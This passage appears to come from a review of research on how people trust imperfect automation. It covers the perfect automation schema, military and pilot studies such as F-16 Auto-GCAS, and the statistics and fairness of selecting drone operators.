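In two studies, people filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. Those who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid's errors, while high expectations did not predict the loss. The two scores were only weakly related. Huber and colleagues concluded that high expectations and all-or-none thinking might be separate beliefs, and that all-or-none thinking was probably the better measure of the schema. It is unclear from the abstract whether the participants were students.

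If only all-or-none thinking predicts the fall in trust, people can expect a great deal from a machine and still forgive its mistakes. This considerably changes the original idea of Dzindolet and colleagues, who thought trust fell so far because expectations had been so high.

High expectations may still affect how people respond to a machine's performance. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*, 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in its reliability. That sensitivity could help, since people should trust a machine less when it gets worse. Losing trust after a machine's first visible mistake is different if the machine is as reliable as before.

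Three further studies measured how much people trusted a machine rather than how far their trust fell. Two used a robot simulator, and the third asked F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control of the aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. Lyons, Ho and colleagues explain that pilots flying properly working aircraft into terrain is a significant cause of pilot deaths. In all three studies, people with higher expectations of automation reported more trust, but all-or-none thinking was not positively related to trust.

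These findings are compatible with those from 2015, because all-or-none thinking should have little effect on a pilot's trust in Auto-GCAS until the pilot sees or hears of a mistake. The survey can't show that high expectations caused the pilots' trust, since pilots who had seen Auto-GCAS work well might have come to expect more from automation in general. The survey also measured what pilots said about the system, not whether they left it switched on.

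The questionnaire has problems. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) gave it to 475 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Answers within each half were not very consistent, with an internal reliability of .69 for high expectations and .64 for all-or-none thinking. The correlation between the two halves was also unstable. It was .60 after adjustment for measurement error, compared with .05 and .38 in the two samples from 2015.

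In the same survey, high expectations correlated .35 with the general propensity to trust machines, while all-or-none thinking had almost no relation to it (−.04). This helps to explain the results for trust, because high expectations partly reflect a general readiness to trust. People with high expectations also said they would check machines less often when busy (−.25). But they were imagining situations such as riding in a self-driving car, so their answers are weak evidence of complacency.

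In 2022 Gibson, Capiola and colleagues published a revised questionnaire that measured both beliefs more consistently than the old one. But the two questionnaires were about equally good at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to use it and whether they endorsed its use.

More consistent answers strengthen a correlation only slightly. If the true correlation between all-or-none thinking and some outcome were .30, a scale with a reliability of .64 would show about .24. Raising the reliability to .85 would increase that to about .28, and few studies are large enough to detect that improvement. A bigger limitation is that all three outcomes were opinions or intentions. Even trust in a specific machine may not predict its use. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found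 this with 17 active-duty military aviators.

### Do people forgive humans more easily?

The questionnaires compare people who hold the schema strongly with people who don't. Dzindolet and colleagues also claimed that people in general expect more from machines than from humans and forgive machines less. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) tested this claim in three online experiments. The participants were adults with an average age of about 33, who received £1.40 for ten minutes' work.

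Each participant made ten decisions, each with the help of a recommendation. The experimenters said that the recommendations came from an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague, and that the source was more than 90% reliable. For half the participants, all ten recommendations were right, but for the rest the seventh was obviously wrong, such as to grant a full loan to someone with no job and large debts. At the end, everyone rated their trust from 0 to 100.

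| Average trust | Experienced colleague | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications (281 people) | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Simulated X-rays (268 people) | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical containers (274 people) | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

People trusted the colleague most in all three experiments. The wrong recommendation lowered trust significantly in the X-ray and chemical tasks, but the drop in the loan task narrowly missed significance (p = .053). Trust in the colleague fell about as much as trust in the machines. Rieger and colleagues therefore proposed an "imperfect automation schema", in which people trust machines less than human experts from the start but forgive both equally.

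In the loan task, participants whose source had been right in all ten of its recommendations rated its reliability at 86% on average. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people underestimate imperfect machines because they expect perfection and then react too strongly to errors. That cannot be the whole explanation if people also underestimate a source that has made no errors.

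The result on forgiveness is less certain because Rieger and colleagues removed 77 of the 450 people who had received the wrong recommendation. These 77 had copied it exactly, and the researchers could not tell whether they had trusted it too much or had not been paying attention. If overtrusting people were more common in the machine groups, removing them would have made trust in machines after an error look lower than it was.

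Whether people trust automation more than a human also depends on the human's expertise. Rieger and colleagues point out that the human helpers in earlier experiments were not experts. In a later online experiment, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, compared an AI with a human expert and a human novice in a simulated X-ray task. People trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. Trust and use fell when the recommendations became imperfect and recovered when they were right again, and people were equally forgiving of all three.

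This experiment largely reconciles the old and new results. People expect more from a machine than from a human, but only if the human is a beginner. The comparison with an expert is more relevant to a gunner choosing between a robot agent and an experienced crew member. But the experiment does not support the idea that people forgive machines less, since participants did not forgive even the novice more than the AI.

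### A trait, a general bias or an outdated expectation?

Most people do not agree with the statements in the questionnaire, which suggests that the schema is not a general human bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, Merritt and colleagues' 475 participants averaged 2.65 for high expectations and 2.70 for all-or-none thinking, both slightly below the midpoint, toward disagreement. If the scores followed a bell curve, about three in ten participants would have scored above the midpoint for high expectations.

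People may still hold machines to a higher standard than humans without expecting them to meet it. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, hospital staff said they would accept fewer errors from an AI that reads medical images than from human readers. These answers describe the error rate they would tolerate, which may differ from the rate they expected.

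People may demand perfection from automation partly because they believe machines do not learn from their mistakes. The review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* covers two studies in which patients thought that people could learn from errors but AI systems could not. If an error reveals a permanent fault, it makes sense to lose more trust over it. People can also revise this belief when a machine does improve.

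In other experiments, people show no general reluctance to use machines. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants knew that an algorithm and another human were equally accurate, and 66% chose to delegate a decision to the algorithm. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers reviewed a wrong grade. They were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed that an AI had given it, so if anything they were more forgiving of a machine's error. When the grade was too generous, believing that it came from an AI made no significant difference.

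A machine's name can also affect how much people trust it after an error. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* reports an experiment with about 650 people in which trust after an error averaged 67 out of 100 for a system called "AI" and 63 for one called an "algorithm". The difference remained after adjustment for trust just before the error. But Rieger and colleagues found almost no difference between an AI and a conventional system, so the effect may depend on the task or on how experimenters describe the systems.

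Expectations may also have changed since the Cameron University experiments, as people have become used to software that makes mistakes. The evidence is weak, because the newer experiments also used a different task and a different kind of human helper. In the 2024 experiment, people still trusted a machine more than a novice, which suggests that at least part of the old result still holds. A fair test would repeat the original experiments with the same photographs and the same kind of human helper.

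If the schema is a stable trait, a person's score should stay about the same over months and across different machines, and it should predict how that person reacts to errors. The 2015 result for all-or-none thinking is the best evidence that it predicts these reactions. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* reports a more detailed test with 130 people, whose average age was about 23. Each used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while looking for threats in drone photographs. An automated detector announced "danger" or "clear" and was right 62% to 70% of the time. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 rounds.

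The researchers, Chung and Yang, sorted them by their trust ratings. In the largest group, 91 people, trust changed gradually with the detector's successes and failures. Another 14 people had trust that swung widely, and 25 "disbelievers" had very low trust throughout. (Guessing the commonest pattern for everyone would thus have matched Chung and Yang's 70% accuracy, though their method also aimed to identify the two rarer groups.)

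The disbelievers had the lowest expectations of automation, averaging 1.55 out of 5, compared with 1.88 in the largest group, so they were not people whose high expectations had been disappointed. Averages from Chung and Yang's statistical model also imply that their trust started low, at roughly 18% compared with 64%. However, Chung and Yang compared the groups on 28 characteristics, and the result for high expectations (p = .008) would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

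For the disbelievers, though, a failure counted about 15 times as much as a success in the model, while the two counted about equally for the largest group. All-or-none thinking should produce this imbalance. The disbelievers scored slightly higher on it, at 2.00 compared with 1.80, but the difference was not significant. With only 25 disbelievers, the study had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true difference of that size between them and the largest group.

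Their distrust also affected what they did. They followed the detector without looking at the photographs in 18% of rounds, compared with 42% in the largest group, and checked for themselves in 78%, compared with 51%. The extra checking did not significantly improve their threat detection scores. It took time away from the joystick task, and their total scores were about 11% lower.

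## Do serving soldiers and pilots show the same differences as students?

Most participants in these experiments were students or other civilians. Soldiers might trust machines more or less than students do on average, but the traits that explain differences among students might still explain differences among soldiers. For example, soldiers could all trust a robot a little more than students would, while the soldiers with the highest propensity to trust still trusted it most.

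### A narrower range of ability

Armies test applicants and turn some away, so those accepted are more alike in ability than those who applied. This narrowing, called range restriction, makes an ability look less important than it is. Schuster and colleagues found a correlation of .55 between spatial ability and success among 60 students who planned routes for a ground robot. Suppose the same correlation holds among all applicants to an army, their scores follow a bell curve, and the army accepts only those with the highest spatial scores. A researcher who studied the accepted applicants would find the following.

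| Applicants accepted | Correlation | People needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| All | .55 | 24 |
| Top half | .37 | 56 |
| Top fifth | .29 | 89 |

An extra point of spatial ability improves route planning by the same amount in every row. The correlation falls because the accepted applicants differ less in spatial ability, while everything else that affects route planning varies as much as before. A study of 24 soldiers from the top fifth would fail to detect the relation about seven times in ten, and researchers might wrongly conclude that spatial ability does not affect soldiers' route planning.

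Real armies do not select people on spatial ability alone, so the reduction would normally be smaller. Universities also select their students, and a student sample may therefore have a narrow range too. Selecting people by ability does little to narrow the range of attitudes such as propensity to trust, unless those attitudes correlate with ability. So if propensity to trust predicted trust poorly among soldiers, range restriction would probably not be the reason.

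### Rank, trade and time with the machine

Military service also creates differences not found among students. *Understanding Is Key*, an analysis of trust in a real-world automation system, points out that laboratory participants have little experience with the system, and that some aspects of trust may take longer to develop than an experiment lasts. Within a single company, some soldiers may have used a robot for a year and others not at all.

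Studying newcomers and experienced users together can hide the effect of a trait. If trusting and wary operators come to expect much the same of a robot as they use it, propensity to trust will predict trust well among newcomers and poorly among experienced users. A combined analysis would give a middling correlation that described neither group.

The effect of experience on trust is also hard to isolate. Soldiers with more years of service tend to be older and more senior, and they may have learned on earlier, worse machines. A soldier's job affects which robots they see, since robot mechanics see mostly broken ones. Deployments can change opinions in either direction, depending on how the equipment performed. Trust can also affect how much experience soldiers get, since they avoid robots they distrust.

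Soldiers also hear about machines from one another. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) describes trust in an unfamiliar robot as depending partly on "imported information", which can include past dealings with the military branch that supplies it. If soldiers in one unit all hear the same stories, trust may differ more between units than within them, and a study of a single unit would miss most of the variation.

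Researchers have begun to look at differences between services. BAE Systems (2019) interviewed 20 people from the army, the air force and the surface and submarine branches of the navy, along with seven civilians, about their trust in technology. Interviews like these can suggest what to measure, but with only 20 people across four branches, and submariners the largest group, it is hard to tell differences between branches from differences between individuals.

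### Cadets, students and older adults

Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, compared a military group directly with civilians. They surveyed 59 undergraduates, 53 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point and 36 adults aged about 70. The published statistics imply that the analysis included only 51 cadets. The cadets were officers in training, about 19 years old, so they had little military service.

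Each person read 16 short stories about someone using a technology, such as a weather radio, online banking, a car's blind-spot alert or a pacemaker. The technology worked well in half of the stories and failed in the other half. Half of the technologies only gave information, while the others made a decision or acted on it. After each story, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character should trust the technology.

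| Average trust | Students | Cadets | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology worked well | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Technology failed | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Technology gave information | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Technology decided or acted | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Cadets and students did not differ significantly in overall trust. Students trusted the technology much more when it worked than when it failed, but cadets' ratings did not differ significantly between the two cases. Cadets, unlike students, distinguished between technologies that informed and those that acted. Students and older adults trusted consumer electronics and transport technology more than banking and health technology, while cadets showed no significant difference among the four.

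Pak and colleagues suggest that cadets treat automation as a teammate and that military culture requires them to trust teammates and authority, but the researchers measured neither attitude. The explanation also fits only half of the result. Someone who trusts a machine as a teammate should trust it when it works, yet the cadets trusted working technology less than the students did. Pak and colleagues suggest that the cadets had low trust in machines that act because they may have encountered combat training systems whose mistakes have grave consequences.

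A simpler explanation may be that two labels were swapped by mistake in the cadets' data. The cadets' averages for technology that informed or acted (5.8 and 3.5) are almost the same as the students' averages for technology that worked or failed (5.6 and 3.5). The other two pairs are also similar, as a swap would produce. The paper does label some examples inconsistently. It gives a pacemaker as an example of reliable technology and a weather radio as an example of unreliable technology, but its table of scenarios lists them the other way round.

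The cadets' ratings of health devices that act by themselves are also odd. They averaged 2.7 across one device that worked and one that failed. Even if every cadet gave the failing device the lowest possible rating, the working one could have averaged at most 4.4. None of this proves that anyone swapped the labels, but someone should check the original data before treating insensitivity to reliability as a feature of military culture.

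Pak and colleagues also measured complacency potential, on a scale from 16 to 80. The cadets averaged 51.6 and the students 51.5, so this trait cannot explain why their trust differed. Students at the same university had averaged only 43.4 about three years earlier. The students in this study therefore scored much closer to the cadets than to the earlier students, which is a reason not to treat students as one fixed group.

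The study measured only stated trust, which participants reported on behalf of a fictional character. No participant used a machine, and none of the technologies was military. The study also doesn't show whether complacency potential predicts trust among cadets as well as it does among students, because groups with equal averages can still differ in that relation.

### Seventeen Army aviators

Ranes and colleagues came closer to testing the student findings on serving personnel. Their 17 active-duty aviators had an average age of 39 and about 2,200 flight hours each. In four rounds of about five minutes, each aviator did four simulated tasks at once: monitoring systems, communicating, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% accurate in two rounds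 and 90% accurate in the other two.

Aviators who scored higher on a six-question measure of propensity to trust before the rounds also reported more trust in the automation afterwards (p = .047). The published figures imply a correlation of about .49, compared with .33 between general trust and trust in the map among the students in the convoy study. With only 17 aviators, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to .79. The result is consistent with the student finding that propensity predicts stated trust, but the sample is too small to show whether the relation is stronger or weaker among aviators.

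Like stated trust, propensity did not predict use. Ranes and colleagues examined how often aviators switched the automation on unprompted, how often they followed a prompt, and how long they left the automation on, which they call "reliance". They describe a gap between belief and behavior. But if the true correlation between propensity and use were .30, a study of 17 people would detect it only about one time in five. The link may be as weak among aviators as it seems to be among students, or the study may have been too small to detect a stronger one.

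The task made a much clearer difference. Across 68 opportunities for each task, aviators switched the automation on unprompted 59 times for managing resources and 51 times for tracking, but only 25 times for communications and 24 for monitoring. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher. This fits Chen and Terrence's suggestion that busy operators turn to the machine for help, and here the researchers recorded how people used the automation. Ranes and colleagues did not measure attentional control, so it is unknown whether aviators who find it hard to divide their attention turn to automation more than others when busy.

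Aviators used the automation about equally often at 70% and 90% accuracy, but the rounds were short and gave them little time to notice the difference. The result is therefore only weak support for the finding that cadets' trust did not vary with reliability. Pak and colleagues also cite an experiment with a military task in which civilian students' trust did not vary with reliability either, so this insensitivity is not limited to military personnel.

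There is much less evidence on video games. Aviators who played for 5 to 15 hours a week scored 5.8 points higher on the tasks than those who played less. This is a large difference, about the same as the one associated with leaving the automation on for an extra 55% of the time in the statistical model. But only two aviators were in the higher-scoring group, and the two who played for more than 15 hours a week did not differ meaningfully from the rest.

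Age and flight hours did not predict task scores. Because task scores measure performance rather than use of automation, this result does not establish Ranes and colleagues' conclusion that aviation experience alone does not shape how people use automation. A more relevant result is that how often aviators said they used automated technology predicted neither trust nor use in the experiment. However, flight hours and general familiarity with technology are different from experience with a particular system, and all the aviators had just received training on the simulator that included this one.

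No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test whether attentional control, spatial ability, the perfect automation schema or knowledge of AI explains how serving soldiers use a robot or an AI agent.

### Pilots who have rarely seen the system act

Researchers have studied how pilots view Auto-GCAS, the collision avoidance system in the F-16s they fly. The Air Force introduced it in September 2014. According to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, a team led by the engineer Nhut Ho had already gathered the views of test pilots, engineers, managers and operational pilots, and its questions were then used in a longer field study. In the first year of that study, Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots about their trust in the system (*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, 2017).

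Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, says in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots initially disliked a technology that takes full control of the aircraft, but that it had saved four pilots since 2014. The test pilots' trust depended partly on the system not activating needlessly.

In a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, only about 12%, or roughly 17 pilots, reported that Auto-GCAS had ever activated for them. The other 125 or so knew from their own flights only that it had not interfered. That is good evidence that the system rarely gives false alarms, but almost no evidence of whether it will act in an emergency. To judge that, they had to depend on training, technical explanations and what they heard about other pilots, including those the system had saved.

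The survey linked pilots' trust to their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation. It is less suited to showing how much an activation changes a pilot's trust, because comparing 17 pilots with 125 would reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of about 0.7 standard deviations. The 17 are also an unusual group because the survey could not include any pilot who died when the system failed.

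*Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* uses survey data from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots to test a model of why they accept Auto-GCAS. Pilots who found the system more useful reported using it considerably more. Those who found it easier to use also tended to find it more useful, though this relation was only moderate. Perceived usefulness is a judgement about one system and may come from experience or other pilots' stories, so the finding does not establish that a general trait affects use. Pilots reported both their opinions and their use themselves, and using the system more may have led them to see it as more useful.

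Among the traits studied in civilians, the perfect automation schema has the most direct evidence from F-16 pilots, since those with higher expectations of automation reported more trust in Auto-GCAS. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a related experiment in which 13 experienced fighter pilots worked with several drones, one of them faulty. The faulty drone did not spoil their trust in the others, although a sample of 13 could easily hide a modest loss of trust or a few pilots who reacted much more strongly than the rest.

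## Can the military select operators who will trust robots appropriately?

If some people work better with robots than others, an army could test for the difference and choose operators accordingly. Barnes and colleagues reported that people with higher spatial ability did better in all the experiments they reviewed, and concluded that the Army's selection criteria should account for individual abilities and personality. Chen and colleagues also discussed personnel selection after their experiment with 64 students.

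Spatial tests would be a convenient way for an army to select robot operators. The cube comparison test takes three minutes and needs no robot, so recruiters could give it to thousands of people before spending anything on training. But the evidence for selecting operators this way, such as Lathan and Tracey's maze experiment, concerns operators' performance rather than their trust in robots.

### How the US Air Force chooses drone crews

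The US Air Force at first took its drone pilots from crewed aircraft or straight from ordinary pilot training, which left fewer pilots for other aircraft. In 2009 it created a separate career for drone pilots and a course for officers who had never flown. *Predictive validity of pilot selection instruments for remotely piloted aircraft training outcome* (Carretta, 2013) describes the selection methods for that course as very similar to the existing ones for pilots. Those tests generally predict results in drone training, although there are few studies and their samples are small.

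The Predator and Reaper, two large armed drones, also need a sensor operator, who runs the cameras, tracks targets and guides the weapons. Chappelle, McDonald and King (2010), in *Psychological Attributes Critical to the Performance of MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper*, asked serving crew members what qualities that job requires. They interviewed 69 people, including 47 pilots but only 16 sensor operators. The researchers drew more than 130 attributes from the interviews and earlier research. They merged those that overlapped and kept the ones that at least three of four groups of interviewees considered necessary, which left 21. Thirteen pilots then reviewed the list. An attribute needed 90% agreement to stay, so two objections were enough to remove it.

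The final list included spatial reasoning and the ability to sustain attention and divide it between sights and sounds. These are close to the abilities ARL had studied. The list also included personality traits such as composure and humility, but nothing about judging whether a machine is right. The trust the experts valued was trust in other crew members to do their jobs.

Chappelle and colleagues interviewed experienced crews about what they believed, but did not test anyone. They cautioned that it was unclear which mental abilities mattered most, or whether a lack of them was why some sensor operators had struggled. *Important and Critical Psychological Attributes of USAF MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper* (Chappelle, McDonald and McMillan, 2011) also draws on expert opinion to list the qualities that drone pilots need.

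In *Identifying Best Bet Entry-Level Selection Measures for US Air Force*, Paullin, Ingerick and colleagues (2011) looked for tests to match such lists. They settled on 21 critical characteristics and found that tests the Air Force already used, or could easily get, covered most of them. They also built a new multitasking test, in which people memorize a list, do simple sums, watch a display and listen for information at the same time. They said this test needed more evaluation before the Air Force used it to make decisions. Some skills still had no suitable test, including judgement and decision-making, which an operator needs when deciding whether to follow an agent's suggestion.

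A later Air Force project looked more directly at work with automation. In *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) warned that such work might require aptitudes that entry tests do not measure. When they pooled correlations from earlier studies, mental skills such as working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) seemed important to performance. The results for personality appeared to vary with the circumstances.

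Brady and colleagues also examined which traits are associated with trust, but that information alone has limited use for selection. An army that chose trusting people would get operators who trusted a robot more, which would help only if most operators would otherwise trust it too little.

### Recruiting gamers

Armed forces now need many more drone operators, and some are looking for them among gamers. Harding (2026) reports in *Mapping Russia's call to Xbox warriors to wage its Ukraine drone offensive* that Russia is recruiting a drone force of 165,000 and wants people with console skills. Russia has also used a video game to recruit operators for Shahed attack drones, according to Geekweek Interia's *Rosja ma nowy sposób na werbowanie nastolatków. Chodzi o grę wideo*.

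*There's no catch* (The Insider, 2026) reports that the Russian Defense Ministry's recruitment campaign for its drone forces had moved into schools and universities by the summer. *Russia's military drone industry is cultivating its next generation of recruits* (Antonova, 2026) found that children's drone clubs had spread across the country in four years. Some coaches say openly that their students go to war once they have learned to fly.

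Ukraine prefers drone recruits who have mastered a helicopter mission in the game *Grand Theft Auto*, according to Qué!'s *Ucrania recluta jugadores de GTA para operar drones FPV* (2026). If so, the mission works as a rough selection test because it is a small sample of flying. However, the recruits are to fly first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by hand while watching video from the drone's camera. That job depends heavily on steering skill and may hardly involve judging a software agent's advice.

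Ramallo-Luna and colleagues provide better evidence that gamers steer well. In their study, 51 volunteers who had never handled a drone flew a simulated quadcopter. The 22 gamers, who played at least five hours a week, finished faster and made fewer errors than the other 29. The published statistics correspond to correlations of about .58 for time and .66 for errors, which are very large for this field. The researchers suggest using games to assess future drone pilots.

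But the volunteers were complete beginners, so familiarity with a controller may explain much of the difference. An army needs to know who will be best at the end of training. They also had no automated adviser, so the experiment cannot show whether gamers are better at telling good advice from bad.

The US Army has created a specialty for drone operators, 15X. *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that recruits and experienced soldiers take the same 15-week course in Arizona. The commander in charge expects to have trained 770 operators by the end of 2026.

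*Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is also looking for about 100 drone pilots and building a standing registry of operators. These pilots will test prototypes, and *Only five months of flying experience could get you a spot* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that five months of flying may be enough to qualify. The latter article's title in search results quotes the reasoning that a drone that works well only for an expert "isn't ready". On that view, an army should build machines that most of its soldiers can use instead of searching for the few who can cope with a difficult one.

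### How much does a test gain?

The average gain from selection equals the test's correlation with the outcome multiplied by the average standard score of the people chosen. A standard score is how many standard deviations someone scores above or below the average applicant. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 30% of applicants have an average standard score of 1.16. With a correlation of .30, their expected gain is .30 × 1.16, or about 0.35 standard deviations on the outcome.

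| Applicants accepted | Average standard score of those accepted | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.53 |
| Top 30% | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Top 80% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Top 90% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |

A gain of 0.35 is useful but modest. About 64 in 100 of the people chosen would do better than the average applicant, compared with 50 in 100 if the army chose at random. If it had to accept 90% of applicants, only about 52 in 100 would do better.

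Mass recruitment leaves little room for selection. If 200,000 suitable people applied to join a drone force of 165,000, a test that correlated .30 with an outcome would improve the force's average on that outcome by only about 0.09 standard deviations. When Chappelle and colleagues conducted their interviews, the US Air Force was assigning many trainee image analysts to sensor operator work they had not volunteered for. A selection test could have helped only if the Air Force had been able to send the low scorers elsewhere.

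By the same arithmetic, a better reason to advertise to gamers may be that a larger applicant pool lets an army be more selective. If an army that accepts 80% of applicants attracts twice as many for the same number of places, it can take the top 40%, which raises the gain from 0.10 to 0.29. This works even if the new applicants are no better than the old ones, provided the army has a test that predicts the outcome it wants.

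A new test also improves selection by less than the table shows if an army already uses other tests. Suppose the existing tests correlate .40 with performance, a new spatial test correlates .30, and the old and new scores correlate .50. Combining them optimally raises the correlation with performance only from .40 to about .42. If the army takes the top 30%, the gain in average performance rises from 0.46 to 0.48 standard deviations. Paullin and colleagues recommended weighing this sort of improvement against the extra testing time before developing more tests.

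Published correlations can also understate how useful a test is, because people an army has already accepted vary less in their scores than applicants do (range restriction). A spatial test might therefore be more useful for selection than a study of serving operators suggests.

### Good operators for which machine?

All these gains are in whatever outcome the test predicts. Researchers usually validate a test against performance in training or on a task, neither of which measures how well calibrated a person's trust is. For example, a trainee could pass a course in which the software never made a wrong suggestion, and so never have to reject one.

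Selecting for performance might improve trust calibration slightly. Suppose a test correlates .30 with performance, performance correlates .30 with calibration, and the test is related to calibration only through performance. The test would then correlate .09 (.30 × .30) with calibration. Selecting the top 30% of applicants on the test would improve calibration by about 0.10 standard deviations, less than a third of the gain in performance.

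There may also be no single type of good operator. In the gunner experiment, high perceived attentional control seemed to improve performance with a miss-prone aid but worsen it with a false-alarm-prone one. If the correlations with performance were .30 and −.30, selecting the top 30% on attentional control would raise average performance by 0.35 standard deviations with the miss-prone aid and lower it by the same amount with the other. Selecting the bottom 30% would do the reverse, so no cut-off would improve performance with both aids.

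The harmful effect in the crossover did not recur in the second RoboLeader experiment. If that effect is not real, this objection is weaker, because choosing people with high attentional control would help with one kind of aid and do no harm with the other.

A software update can also change the kind of error an aid makes. If engineers set the aid to give alerts on less evidence, it will miss fewer enemies but give more false alarms. An army that chose its operators to suit the old version might then have the wrong people for the new one. Brady and colleagues similarly warned that research tied to performance with present-day systems would have limited value in future.

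A test for selecting Army drone operators would be hard to validate because the training course keeps changing. According to Nieberg, the 15X instructors have about 30 kinds of drones to cover and adjust the course for every class. Researchers would need about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .30 between a test and course results. With about 30 soldiers in a class, they would need three classes, and each would take a slightly different course. The instructors want soldiers who can learn new equipment within hours, so a test of how quickly people learn a machine's faults might stay useful longer than a test of how well they use one particular machine.

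An army could measure trust calibration directly by having applicants work with an imperfect agent and counting how many good and bad suggestions they accept. Halfway through, the testers could change the agent's errors from false alarms to misses and see who adjusts. The army would then not have to guess calibration from spatial ability or gaming experience.

A fairly good agent makes few errors, so a test that uses one gives applicants few to catch. If the agent is right 80% of the time, 50 suggestions include only ten bad ones. An applicant who catches 60% of bad suggestions in the long run would catch four to eight of them in about 90% of sessions. A weaker applicant who catches 40% would usually catch two to six, so the test would often fail to tell the two apart. Testers could use a longer session or a worse agent, but a worse agent deserves less trust, so applicants who did well with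 it might be too suspicious of the real one.

### Faking and fairness

The attentional control survey was designed for research, where people have little reason to lie, but an applicant who wants to operate drones can easily guess which answers look best.

Suppose one applicant in five exaggerates enough to raise their score by a full standard deviation, and exaggeration is unrelated to real ability. If an army accepts the top 30%, the exaggerators will take about 40% of the places. An honest applicant's chance of acceptance falls from 30% to 23%, while an exaggerator's rises to 60%. The army's expected gain falls only from 0.35 to 0.32 standard deviations, so the main harm in this example is to the honest applicants.

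Another problem with trust questionnaires is that people applying to work with robots would probably claim to trust them, so an army that favored high scores would select for enthusiasm, whether or not its robots were reliable. Applicants can practice for a timed spatial test, but they cannot fake a high score on it.

Paullin and colleagues developed a self-report questionnaire about preferred working conditions and tried it with 91 enlisted trainees and 101 officer trainees. They thought it would work best for helping potential recruits judge whether drone work suited them. People answering for their own benefit have little reason to exaggerate.

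Tests can also reject a larger share of women than men. If women averaged half a standard deviation below men on a test, a cut-off that accepted 30% of men would accept only about 15% of women. Paullin and colleagues proposed two sets of tests for each drone job and noted that one set included tests with some evidence of smaller score differences between the sexes.

The difference in performance could be much smaller than the difference in test scores. If the test correlates .30 with performance within each sex, and men and women differ in nothing else that affects performance, women would average only 0.15 standard deviations below men. About 25% of women would perform as well as the top 30% of men, but a cut-off that accepted 30% of men would accept only 15% of women. A lower cut-off would narrow the gap, accepting 90% of men and 78% of women, but the army would lose most of the benefit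 of testing.

Gaming would be an even less fair criterion than spatial ability if it excluded people who had never had the chance to practice. It would also favor men if male applicants played more than female applicants.

Older recruits could be at a disadvantage too, because people tend to slow down on timed tests as they age. This matters for a course like the Army's, which retrains experienced soldiers alongside people straight from basic training. A veteran might take longer to compare two cubes but be much better at recognizing when software suggests a dangerous route.

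### Assigning people instead of rejecting them

Despite these problems, selection could give an army better multitaskers. An operator who can keep up with several tasks has more time to check what an agent suggests. That does not guarantee that the operator will trust the agent appropriately, but an operator with no time to check is unlikely to catch a mistake. Working memory and multitasking tests also measure what people can do, so they avoid the main weakness of the attentional control survey.

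Tests could also help an army assign each person a job or display. Unlike selection, this can work even when the army has to accept everyone. Suppose a test correlates .30 with performance in one job and −.30 in another, so that a single cut-off for both jobs would be useless. If the army puts the top half of scorers in the first job and the bottom half in the second, both groups will do about 0.24 standard deviations better on average than with random assignment.

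Among Chen and colleagues' 64 students, those with high perceived attentional control noticed more threats when they steered the robot, while the others noticed more when it drove itself. The interaction was fairly strong statistically (F(1,57) = 10.6, p ≈ .002). An army with both kinds of robot could try assigning people accordingly, but it would first need to repeat the result with soldiers and find a measure of attentional control that is harder to fake.

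The case for matching people to displays is weaker. In the gunner experiment with error-free cues, students' display preferences varied with their spatial ability, but Barnes and colleagues report that the vibrating belt alone helped most of them about as much as the belt with a visual display. Giving people the display they prefer might make them more comfortable without helping them find more targets.

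Assigning people by score also improves overall performance much less if the same people are better at both jobs. If scores correlate .30 with performance in the first job and .10 with performance in the second, putting the high scorers in the first job raises performance there by 0.24 standard deviations but lowers it in the second by 0.08. The average gain across everyone is 0.08. If both correlations were .30, the average gain would be zero, but an army might still want its best operators in the job where mistakes would kill the most people.

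## Can training make up for these differences?

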